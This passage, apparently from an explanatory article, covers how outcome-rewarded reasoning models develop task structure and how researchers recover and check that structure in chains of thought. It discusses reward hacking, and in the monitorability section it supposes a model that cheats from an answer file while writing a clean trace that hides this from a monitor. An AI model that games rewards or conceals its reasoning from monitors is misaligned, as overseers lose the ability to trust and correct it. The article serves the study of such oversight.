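# Checking task structure that emerges from end-to-end reinforcement learning of reasoning models

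## Task structure that is specified and task structure that is learned

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to write out their working at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and many other developers have since built their own. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. The model learns to split problems into parts without being told how, and the working it writes is the only visible record of how it splits them.

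An older plan for keeping AI systems checkable assumed that people would know the parts of a task because they had chosen them or at least reviewed them. A supervisor of a reasoning model instead has to infer from the model's text what the parts were, whether the model did each one properly, and whether the answer came from them at all.

### Process and outcome supervision

Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, set out the older plan in a 2022 statement that placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", which means they are trained or graded on the steps they take. Outcome-based systems are optimised end to end. Developers adjust every part of the system at once to improve the final result, and they train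 or grade the system only on that result.

One of Ought's examples of trust in process is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. They couldn't test designs by launching the telescope repeatedly. Another example is a literature review on whether iron supplements help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study has a similar population, is a randomised trial and has a low enough risk of bias. The reviewer then excludes the studies that fail and combines the rest. Anyone can check one of these steps without knowing the review's conclusion.

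Ought describes the basic problem in building such a system as reducing long tasks to short tasks that are meaningful on their own. For example, the question "Is this study a randomised trial?" has a right answer regardless of how the rest of the system uses it. Ought contrasts this with MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of the game world, but developers trained all three together to maximise reward. The "world model" therefore only has to be useful to the other two networks, and need not represent the world in a way a person could interpret.

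Ought had two reasons for preferring process-based systems to outcome-based ones. Outcome data for long-range forecasting or policy is difficult or impossible to get, and a capable enough system optimised on an outcome measure will eventually game it. But Ought acknowledged that there is also pressure in the other direction, because training a whole system on a global metric improves the metric, even as the system's once meaningful parts stop making sense in isolation. Ought hoped that a process-based system could resist this by evaluating each proposed change and rejecting those that blurred a component's role. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Ought's statement doubted this, and asked why the people maintaining a real system would add such a rule when they would face strong pressure to optimise end to end. The rise of reasoning models suggests that the commenter was closer to right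 about mathematics and code.

In Ought's approach, the designer could decompose a task or the system could do it on the fly, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". This approach differs from a reasoning model in that the decomposition is explicit, regardless of who does it. The decomposition is an output, stated before or apart from the work, that a supervisor can examine like any other subtask. A reasoning model trained on outcomes has learned task structure that it need never state, so a reader has to infer it from the work itself.

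### Chains of thought, reasoning models and verifiable rewards

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a model's written working its usual name, chain of thought. A chain of thought (also called a trace) is a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. Wei and colleagues got models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, set a new best score on a benchmark of school word problems. When they asked for the chain after the answer instead, accuracy fell to roughly the level without a chain, so on those problems it mattered that the working came first. This result is an average over a benchmark and doesn't establish anything about a single trace. Wei and colleagues thought a chain of thought could help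 a model decompose a problem and suggest how it might have reached its answer, but they left a full account of the computation behind an answer as an open question.

A reasoning model does more than copy a few examples, because reinforcement learning has shaped how it writes its chain. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned this way to break tricky steps into simpler ones and to switch approach when the current one wasn't working. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could find. They specified the layout of the response but not the content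 of the reasoning. The model still developed checking, reflection and the exploration of alternatives, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Outside readers may not see the trace at all, since OpenAI decided to hide o1's raw chains and show users a model-written summary instead.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods scored answers with a learned model of human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function, for instance one that extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer, and gives a fixed reward for a match and nothing otherwise. *ReSyn* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that developers sometimes add a reward for keeping to a format. According to *VeriGate* (2026), such a reward is reliable and hard to game when the verifier is trustworthy,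 but it gives no direct information about which steps were useful. If only the outcome is rewarded, a trace that reaches the right answer through two cancelling errors gets the same reward as an error-free derivation. Process reward models do score individual steps, but they are learned models and make mistakes.

### Four checks on a small example

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? A designer who wanted an explicit decomposition could assign three counts and a combination:

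- multiples of 3 up to 100: 33
- multiples of 5 up to 100: 20
- multiples of 15 up to 100: 6
- combination: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47

The last line uses inclusion-exclusion. Adding the totals for the two sets counts every number in both sets twice, so the overlap has to be subtracted once. A supervisor can make four checks when the task is written out like this.

1. The subtasks together suffice for the task. A supervisor can confirm this before anyone counts anything. A designer who forgot the multiples of 15 would get 53 from two perfectly correct counts.
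2. Each subtask result is correct. A count of 34 for the multiples of 3 is wrong whatever happens to it later, and dividing 100 by 3 exposes it.
3. The answer comes from the subtask results. Whoever does the combining receives 33, 20 and 6, and has nothing else to go on.
4. A reader can follow all of it. School arithmetic is enough here.

For comparison, here is an invented example of the trace a reasoning model might write for the same question.

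> I'll list them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 21, 24... This is going to be long and I'll lose count. I'll count multiples instead.
>
> There are 33 multiples of 3, since 99 = 3 × 33, and 20 multiples of 5, for a total of 53.
>
> Wait, 15 and 30 are in both lists, so I've counted them twice. There are six multiples of 15: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. 53 − 6 = 47.
>
> I'll check this on 1 to 15. Listing them gives seven: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. The same method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.
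>
> The answer is 47.

Real traces look like this. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces one in which the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides until it reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

The arithmetic and the answer in the invented trace are correct, but the split into parts changes twice. It starts as a plain listing, becomes two counts that don't suffice, and ends as three counts that do. A supervisor could not have approved the plan before the work began. A reader also has to decide what the parts are, and two sensible readers could disagree about whether the abandoned listing belongs to the structure and whether the test on 1 to 15 is a subtask or an afterthought.

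### Why passing only results forward makes a difference

The check that the answer comes from the subtask results is the easiest to take for granted, because an explicit decomposition can guarantee this by the way its components are connected. If the component that combines the counts doesn't receive the question, it can't use the question to produce the answer. If the 6 is changed to a 7, the component must return 46.

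Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a question-answering system on this principle. Each reasoning step uses two language models. The selection model receives the question and a set of statements, and outputs only the labels of the relevant ones, so it can't make up a fact. The inference model receives only the selected statements, never the question, and generates a conclusion from them. That conclusion is added to the set of statements, and the cycle repeats. Another model determines when to stop, then selects an answer from a list of options based on the last conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan call a trace connected if every statement a step uses is either given at the start or the conclusion of an earlier step, and valid if each conclusion also follows logically. The system's design guarantees that traces are connected, but validity still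 depends on the inference model drawing logical conclusions, which they could make more likely but not guarantee.

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a stricter version. A language model translates the problem into a symbolic language, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from the translation, so the translation fully determines the answer. If the language model mistranslates the problem, the solver will solve the wrong one, so the supervisor's work shifts to checking the translation.

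A free-running trace has no such wiring. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on any of the tokens to its left, as Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlation or Causation*. The model can therefore still draw on the question when it writes "47". The answer may come through the steps, which Fu and colleagues call a causal chain, or straight from the question, with the steps explaining an answer already settled, which they call a common cause. Most real cases are probably a mixture. When they replaced the written steps of GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training, with random ones, its accuracy fell only from 0.998 to 0.994 on addition, but from 0.816 to 0.040 on multiplication. GPT-4 had written out steps before answering in both tasks, but it needed them only for multiplication.

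Writing the trace as subquestions and answers may not be enough to fix this. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on four sets of multiple-choice questions in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared an ordinary chain of thought, subquestions answered in one running text, and subquestions answered in separate contexts, where the model answering a subquestion doesn't see the original question.

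| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that change when the reasoning contains an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a biasing hint (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The subquestion format alone made answers more sensitive to the reasoning, but it didn't protect against misleading hints, such as a user suggesting the wrong option. If anything, it did slightly worse than a plain chain of thought. Separating the contexts did help against such hints, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Even then, most answers stayed the same when a mistake was inserted into the reasoning. Some of that may be harmless, since not every mistake affects the answer. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues also note that the final step includes the original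 question along with the subanswers, so the model can still ignore the subanswers.

### Four properties of a trace

Legibility is the degree to which a given reader can follow a trace. The invented trace is legible to anyone who remembers what a multiple is. If it were shortened to "33 + 20 − 6", a mathematician could still follow it, but a child would not know where the 6 came from. Legibility does not depend on correctness. If the trace had wrongly listed a seventh multiple of 15 and finished at 46, it would be just as easy to read.

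Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer. The count is a stock exercise, so a model could have learned the answer 47 from similar problems in its training data. If it started from that number and wrote the counting to fit, the trace would be unfaithful even though every line was true. Conversely, a model that actually counts 34 multiples of 3 and uses that count to reach 48 has written a faithful trace of a bad calculation. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts such flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful. A reader therefore can't tell whether a trace is faithful by checking the arithmetic. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this precise for a chain with one intermediate step. The solution depends only on that written step in perfect stepwise reasoning and only on the question in perfect skip-step reasoning,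 but both can produce the same consistent chain.

A step is load-bearing if the final answer causally depends on it. To test whether "Six" is load-bearing, an experimenter could change it to "Seven" and let the model continue from there. If the answer changed to 46, the step would be load-bearing. If it stayed at 47, the model either wasn't using the line or corrected the error, and it would take more work to tell which. The abandoned listing at the top is probably not load-bearing, since deleting it would leave the count intact, though it may be a faithful record of a false start. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applies this idea to whole traces, arguing that if the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, there is no strong reason to believe it reports where the answer came from.

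*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a trace can fail. A model can write detailed, easily checked steps that its answer doesn't depend on, or its answer can depend heavily on steps too vague for anyone else to use. The paper measures the second problem through sufficiency, the degree to which the trace alone lets a reader reach the model's answer. The invented trace would score well on sufficiency, because even with every "47" deleted, someone who had never seen the question could finish the subtraction.

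Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour from its trace. The monitor is a person or another model that reads the trace and reports errors or misconduct. Suppose the count is part of a test, and the model has access to a file that contains the answers. If the trace includes the line "the file gives 47", a monitor can report the cheating even if the rest is garbled. If the model reads the file but writes only the tidy counting above, the trace is highly legible but doesn't help a monitor detect the cheating. Monitorability therefore depends on the trace, the monitor and the behaviour the monitor is looking for. OpenAI gave monitoring as a reason not to train o1's chain of thought on policy compliance or user preferences, and hoped to read the model's thought process this way, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

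## How outcome-only training produces structure, and how readers recover it

An outcome reward gives one number to a whole trace, with no information about subtasks. Any division of the task in the trace has to come from what the model could already write and from how training uses that number to change the model. A reader who wants to check the division has to infer it from the text.

### One reward for every token

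A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for both R1-Zero and its successor, R1. The model writes a group of traces for each question, and the training procedure scores each trace against the rest of its group. This score is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts the counting question four times, with a reward of 1 for the answer 47 and 0 for anything else.

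| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a list, abandons it, reaches 53, then subtracts the overlap of 6 | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| Miscounts twice: 34 + 20 − 7 | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| Counts 33 and 20 correctly but forgets the overlap | 53 | 0 | −1 |
| Counts 33 and 20 correctly but finds only five multiples of 15 | 48 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct trace gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. Training then makes every token in the correct traces more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can change the model. The abandoned list gets +1, and so do the false counts of 34 and 7, whose errors cancel. The true counts of 33 and 20 get −1 in the traces that end in a wrong answer.

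One group therefore gives poor information about individual steps, but some of the noise averages out over many groups. A model that writes "34 multiples of 3" will usually get the wrong answer, so training makes that line rarer. Looking for overlaps corrects some wrong answers, so training makes it more common. A check that never catches anything appears about equally often in right and wrong traces, so training does little to make it more or less common. In this way, an outcome reward can favour useful subtasks without identifying them, but it can also leave many useless steps in the traces.

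Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, blame sparse rewards for needless checks on trivial steps and repeated verification of settled conclusions. They cut such passages from example traces and used the shortened traces to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built to imitate R1. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average trace shrank by over 40%, from 8,134 tokens to 4,660, while accuracy went from 59.7% to 61.0%. The model evidently didn't need the extra text, but the retraining also included more reinforcement learning with a penalty on length, so the cuts may not explain the whole effect.

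Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when successes are rare. If one trace in a group of sixteen is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each, so training strongly reinforces everything in the correct trace, including any lucky guesses. If every trace gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO, a later variant that drops the division, and DAPO, another that discards questions that no trace solved. Both still rely mainly on the reward for the final answer.

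### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on web pages and e-books with no further instruction. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 traces for each of 32 questions. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy part and a format part. The accuracy part checked final answers in mathematics and ran code against test cases. The format part rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. When all 16 traces for a question follow the format, this part adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out of the advantage.

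Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also tracks ten words that three experts associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are an imperfect measure of a new habit because traces grew longer throughout training and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

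The model could also have picked up the habit in pre-training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning, along with some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that pre-training lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning finds and strengthens the good ones.

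R1 is a less pure case of outcome training than R1-Zero, because DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples with a conversational style of thinking, including R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's human-like patterns may come in large part from this curation. Tidy structure in an R1 trace is therefore weaker evidence about outcome rewards than the same structure in an R1-Zero trace.

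### Why DeepSeek avoided process rewards

DeepSeek could have rewarded good steps directly with a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score outcomes or steps. These reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, records that DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and abandoned them. Its additional reasons are that DeepSeek had trouble defining a single small step in general reasoning and telling whether a given step was right.

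DeepSeek documented reward hacking with a model that scored helpfulness. The scores kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. This is good evidence that a learned reward can stop serving its purpose, but it isn't evidence about step scores in particular. The difficulty of defining a step matters more for supervision because it remains after training. Anyone grading the steps of a finished trace still has to decide where each one begins and ends.

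There is also a theoretical argument that outcome supervision gives up less than one might expect. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares a learner that sees a reward for every step with one that sees only the total. It proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, under standard coverage assumptions (roughly, that the data include enough of the individual situations and actions a good policy would encounter). The second learner therefore doesn't need data covering whole sequences of steps, whose possible number grows exponentially with their length.

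The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to find a policy that earns a high total reward. It doesn't guarantee that the policy's steps will be true, separable or readable. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model that always writes 34 + 20 − 7 for the counting question has a perfect policy for that question, even though a supervisor reading its trace would find two false counts.

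### When splitting a task reduces error

Outcome training can only favour splitting a task if splitting leads to more right answers. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, work out when it should. They treat answering as choosing one option from many, and argue that the chance of error grows as

m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where m is the number of options, D is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. More options hurt in two ways. There are fewer examples of each, so a new question is further from the nearest similar example, which contributes a factor of m^(1/d). The options are also packed more closely together, so the model's prediction has to change faster between them, which contributes another m^(1/d).

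A chain of thought replaces one large choice with a series of smaller ones. The numbers of options multiply to give the size of the whole task, but the errors only add up. Take a task with 4,096 possible answers and suppose d = 4, so that each choice contributes the square root of its number of options. Leaving out the factors that all the splits share, the error bounds are:

| How the task is split | Error bound |
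|---|---|
| One choice among 4,096 | 64 |
| A choice between 2, then a choice among 2,048 | 46.7 |
| Two choices among 64 | 16 |
| Four choices among 8 | 11.3 |
| Twelve choices between 2 | 17.0 |

Equal splits do better than lopsided ones, and the best number of options per step is e^(d/2), here about 7.4. The corresponding number of steps is (2/d) × ln N, where N is the number of possible answers, or about 4.2 here. Splitting further makes things worse because each additional step is another chance to go wrong. Small tasks may not be worth splitting. With four possible answers, one choice has a bound of 2, while two binary choices have a bound of 2.8.

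Nadgir and colleagues tested this on small models trained on artificial tasks. The models made the fewest errors when every level of the task had the same number of options. The researchers also varied the prompts to get longer or shorter reasoning from two existing models. On two mathematics benchmarks and most AIME problems, error was lowest at an intermediate length, but the hardest AIME problems had no clear optimum. Nadgir and colleagues don't claim that this proves an optimal length exists for language models in general. Similarly, Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy on a given problem falls once its traces pass a certain length.

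This helps explain why a model rewarded only for answers would learn to break up a large problem, but it doesn't imply that a person would choose the same parts. Each step in the theory is a choice of the next token, and a series of these choices need not form a subtask with a name. The theory also assumes that the model starts with the set of plausible next steps and can err only by choosing the wrong one.

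### From a trace to a graph

To find the parts of a trace, a reader can split the text into segments, label them, mark which ones depend on which, and assemble them into a tree or graph. Each step involves decisions that the text doesn't determine.

Segmenting a trace is already difficult. R1 separates its text with line breaks, but Marjanović and colleagues found that these don't consistently match units of thought. Yuan and colleagues split traces at words such as "wait". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses markers such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", then merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. The invented counting trace has five paragraphs but only one "Wait", so splitting at line breaks gives five segments and splitting at "Wait" gives two. The first of the two would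 contain the abandoned list, the new plan, both counts and the total.

A finer division by hand might look like this. The roles follow Yuan and colleagues, who call a step "progress" if later steps rely on what it produces, and "review" if it checks, restates or revisits existing material. The link types come from Banfi and colleagues.

| Step | Role | Link to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start listing 3, 5, 6, 9... | progress | none |
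| The list is too long, so count multiples | review | observation on the list |
| 33 multiples of 3 | progress | meta-reflection (follows the new plan) |
| 20 multiples of 5 | progress | meta-reflection (follows the new plan) |
| Total of 53 | progress | inference from the two counts |
| 15 and 30 are in both lists | review | observation on the counts |
| Six multiples of 15 | progress | inference from the overlap |
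| 53 − 6 = 47 | progress | inference from 53 and 6 |
| The method also works on 1 to 15 | review | observation on the method |
| The answer is 47 | review | repetition of 47 |

Banfi and colleagues also use a type called background for steps that supply knowledge or assumptions. They give a language model every pair of steps, and it chooses a type of link, or none, and a strength from 0 to 10. The ten steps above make 45 pairs, but a 200-step trace would make 19,900, which limits the method on long traces.

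A tree links each step to only one earlier step, but "53 − 6 = 47" depends on both the total and the overlap. A graph can show both links. Banfi and colleagues then merge steps that repeat the same content, so the two statements of 47 become one. If the check on 1 to 15 comes from the first 47 and supports the second, merging the two statements creates a loop, which represents the model going back to verify its result. Yuan and colleagues build graphs without loops, so their graph of the same trace would have a different shape.

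Marjanović and colleagues took a coarser approach. They read R1's traces by hand, wrote down the stages they saw, had GPT-4o annotate 400 traces from four kinds of task, and then inspected the results. R1 typically restates the problem, breaks it into subproblems and reaches an interim answer, which it reconsiders, often many times, before committing to a final one. It identifies subtasks and does them as it goes along rather than drawing up a plan and then carrying it out, so a supervisor has no point at which to approve the decomposition.

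One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 120 × 6 = 720, which is right. It then tries fixing one person's seat and gets 240. It keeps returning to the two approaches, and by the twentieth cycle it has a third answer of 480. Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated return to old ideas rumination, and they found more of it on harder mathematics problems. A reader looking for structure in this trace would find at least three competing decompositions of the same task. The stages also don't carry over to every reasoning model. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much like R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss has a very different pattern.

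### What the shape of a trace predicts

If a recovered graph captures something real about the reasoning, its shape should help predict whether the answer is right. Banfi and colleagues tested this with a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input. They gave it the positions, connections and link types, but none of the text. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler methods at predicting whether three small reasoning models had answered graduate-level science questions correctly.

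| Model that wrote the traces | Trace length only (%) | Tree (%) | Graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

Graphs did best every time, but they beat trees by only about two points, and length alone accounts for much of the result. DeepSeek trained the first two models to imitate R1. Only MiMo learned directly from verifiable rewards, and graphs beat length by 3.4 points for that model.

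The graph predictor was more useful for choosing among several attempts. One model wrote five traces for each of 600 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Picking the trace with the most promising graph gave 54.5% accuracy, compared with an average of 43.2%. A process reward model that scored the text of the steps reached 47.1%.

Banfi and colleagues also looked at which steps the predictor relied on. For correct traces, it gave most weight to the first 20–25% of steps, which mainly set up the problem and divided it into subproblems. For incorrect traces, the weight shifted towards steps in the middle that combined many earlier lines of reasoning. This analysis explains the predictor, not the model that wrote the trace, so it doesn't show that good early planning produces right answers or that overloaded steps produce wrong ones. A hard question could cause both the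 overloaded steps and the wrong answer.

The graphs were nearly useless for finding false steps. The same kind of network identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps that contained an error, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. An error can leave the graph unchanged, so whether a step is true has to be checked from its content. In the counting trace, for example, the model could write 34 multiples of 3 instead of 33 and carry the error through without changing the position of any step or the links between them.

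### Dependency graphs in a model's internal states

Researchers can look for structure in a model's hidden states as well as in its text. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a deliberately simple predictor, to predict some property from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information in an accessible form.

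In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for dependency graphs. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, has arrows and no loops.) Their main test used logic problems that come with a complete proof, so they knew the correct graph. They gave the model the facts and rules, followed by only one statement from the proof. The probes then had to predict how deep in the proof the statement lay, how far it was from other statements, and which ones it was directly connected to.

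In Qwen3-14B, the probes did best around layer 25. They did much worse when the model was given the statement without the problem, or when they used only the words, and failed almost completely when the researchers shuffled the correct labels. So the model's internal states contain information about how the parts of a proof fit together, beyond what can be learned from the wording of each statement.

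At the start, the recovered graphs were about equally accurate for problems the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. As the model wrote, they became steadily more accurate in successful attempts and stayed roughly flat in the others. Zhong and colleagues then nudged the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, towards the correct graph partway through its reasoning. On 121 problems that it had originally got wrong, with three attempts at each, the number of correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363, and to 73 with two more nudges later on. Problems it had originally got right were almost unaffected.

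The intervention suggests that the graph information plays some part in the reasoning, though about 80% of the attempts on problems the model had originally failed still failed. The method is of limited use to a supervisor because both the probes and the nudges need the correct graph. The probes show whether a model represents a known proof, but can't by themselves reveal how it is decomposing a problem nobody has solved. Zhong and colleagues tested only datasets whose dependency structure they could write down, including arithmetic and programming problems with worked solutions. They also point out that the same internal graph can be faithfully written out as linear text in several ways, so two traces with steps in a different order may reflect the same reasoning.

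### Compact traces from frontier models

Most of this work uses small models with public traces, but *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the shape of reasoning text from four frontier models on 80 competition mathematics problems. The researchers sorted each text into stages and built a tree, adding a new branch whenever the model returned to an earlier stage. Width is the largest number of steps at any one stage, and depth is the furthest stage reached. In the counting trace, the abandoned list and the count of multiples are two attempts at the same stage, so they would make the tree wider.

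| Model | Median width | Median depth | Median number of steps | Middle half of traces (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 | 18–44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 | 30–90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 | 29–220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 | 45–235 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had by far the most compact trees. They were about as deep as the other models' trees, but Astra branched off or went back less often. The mix of activities was similar in all four models, so Astra hadn't simply stopped planning or checking. But the ranges overlapped a good deal, and on some problems Claude Opus 4.8 was as brief as Astra usually is.

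The same compact tree could come from a model that finds the right route sooner or from one that explores just as much without writing it down. Luo and colleagues favour a combination in which Astra takes a more direct path and also handles elementary steps internally. But they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the text they analysed reflects the models' actual reasoning, so the comparison is safest read as a description of the text.

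They also gave each model's reasoning, without the final answer, to other models to see whether they could use it. Traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 worked almost equally well for all of them. Strong models could also use Astra's traces, but some weaker models recovered noticeably less of Astra's accuracy and sometimes gave a different answer even though the trace contained the right one. The traces differed in content and style as well as compactness, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. A reader who had to supply the missing steps before drawing a graph might have the same difficulty.

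### What a recovered graph leaves open

A recovered graph is the reader's reconstruction, and the text often allows more than one. In the counting trace, the remark about 15 and 30 could be a review of the earlier counts or the start of a new subtask, and the text fits both readings. Banfi and colleagues report 85.3% agreement between their automatic links and human judgements on a sample of 95. This shows that the links are reasonable to draw, but people and an annotating model can agree on a link that played no part in producing the answer. To test whether a link did play a part, an experimenter has to change a step and see what happens to the rest.

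Even when no one disputes the graph, a supervisor still has to check whether the subtasks together suffice for the task, the first of the four checks on the counting example. In the attempt that stops at 53, every calculation is correct, every link is obvious, and the graph is tidier than that of the trace that reached 47. The graph shows no gap where the missing subtask should be. A reader can tell that something is missing only by understanding the task well enough to know that some numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5.

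An explicit decomposition has the same weakness, since its designer can also forget the multiples of 15. But the designer's list of subtasks exists before the work begins, so other people can compare it with what they know about the problem. With a learned structure, the reader first has to reconstruct the list, and may be tempted to fill its gaps with steps the model never took. This hardly matters for school arithmetic, but in a literature review on iron supplements, a reader who didn't know that studies need checking for risk of bias could recover every subtask in the trace correctly and never notice that the model had skipped that check.

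## Checking whether each step is correct

After a reader divides a trace into steps, someone still has to check whether each step is true. A trace can reach the right answer through false steps, as in the counting attempt where the errors in the counts of 34 and 7 cancel out (34 + 20 − 7 = 47). A person could check that trace in a minute, but reasoning models write far more than people can read, so researchers have tried using trained models and logic software to check the steps.

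### How a process reward model works

An outcome reward model reads a question and a whole solution, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model makes an estimate for every step. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), with q for the question, x for the solution and xₜ for its step number t:

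- outcome reward model: p = ORM(q, x)
- process reward model: pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

People can provide the step labels used in training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo the step to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark was labelled "correct" and every step from the mark onwards "incorrect", so "correct" means "correct so far". After dropping about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

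*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train on such labels. The model's estimates for each step, which assume that the earlier steps are right, together imply a probability for each possible position of the first error. The middle column shows estimates that an imperfect process reward model might give for the trace with two cancelling errors.

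| Step | Probability that it is correct | Probability that it is the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 34 multiples of 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 multiples of 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| 7 multiples of 15 | 0.50 | 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.190 |
| 34 + 20 − 7 = 47 | 0.90 | 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.019 |
| No error anywhere | | 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.171 |

The right-hand column adds up to 1. An annotator would mark the count of 34, so training raises the logarithm of the 0.60 in that row.

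The finished model is commonly used to choose among several attempts. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions per problem, added up the scores of the solutions that reached each distinct answer, and kept the best-scoring solution for the answer with the highest total. The scores can also guide a model while it writes or serve as rewards in training, though using them as rewards risks reward hacking. A supervisor, however, wants to use the model to find where a trace went wrong.

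Human labels are expensive, so some developers derive them from final answers instead. Gadetsky and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, a method that labels a step by its potential to lead to a correct answer, which is different from whether the step is true. If a trace wrongly counts 34 multiples of 3, a model that does everything else correctly will reach 48, so the step rightly gets a low score. But if the trace then wrongly counts 7 multiples of 15, the rest of the calculation gives 47, the correct answer, and a label based on success would give this second false count a high score.

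### Right answers with wrong steps

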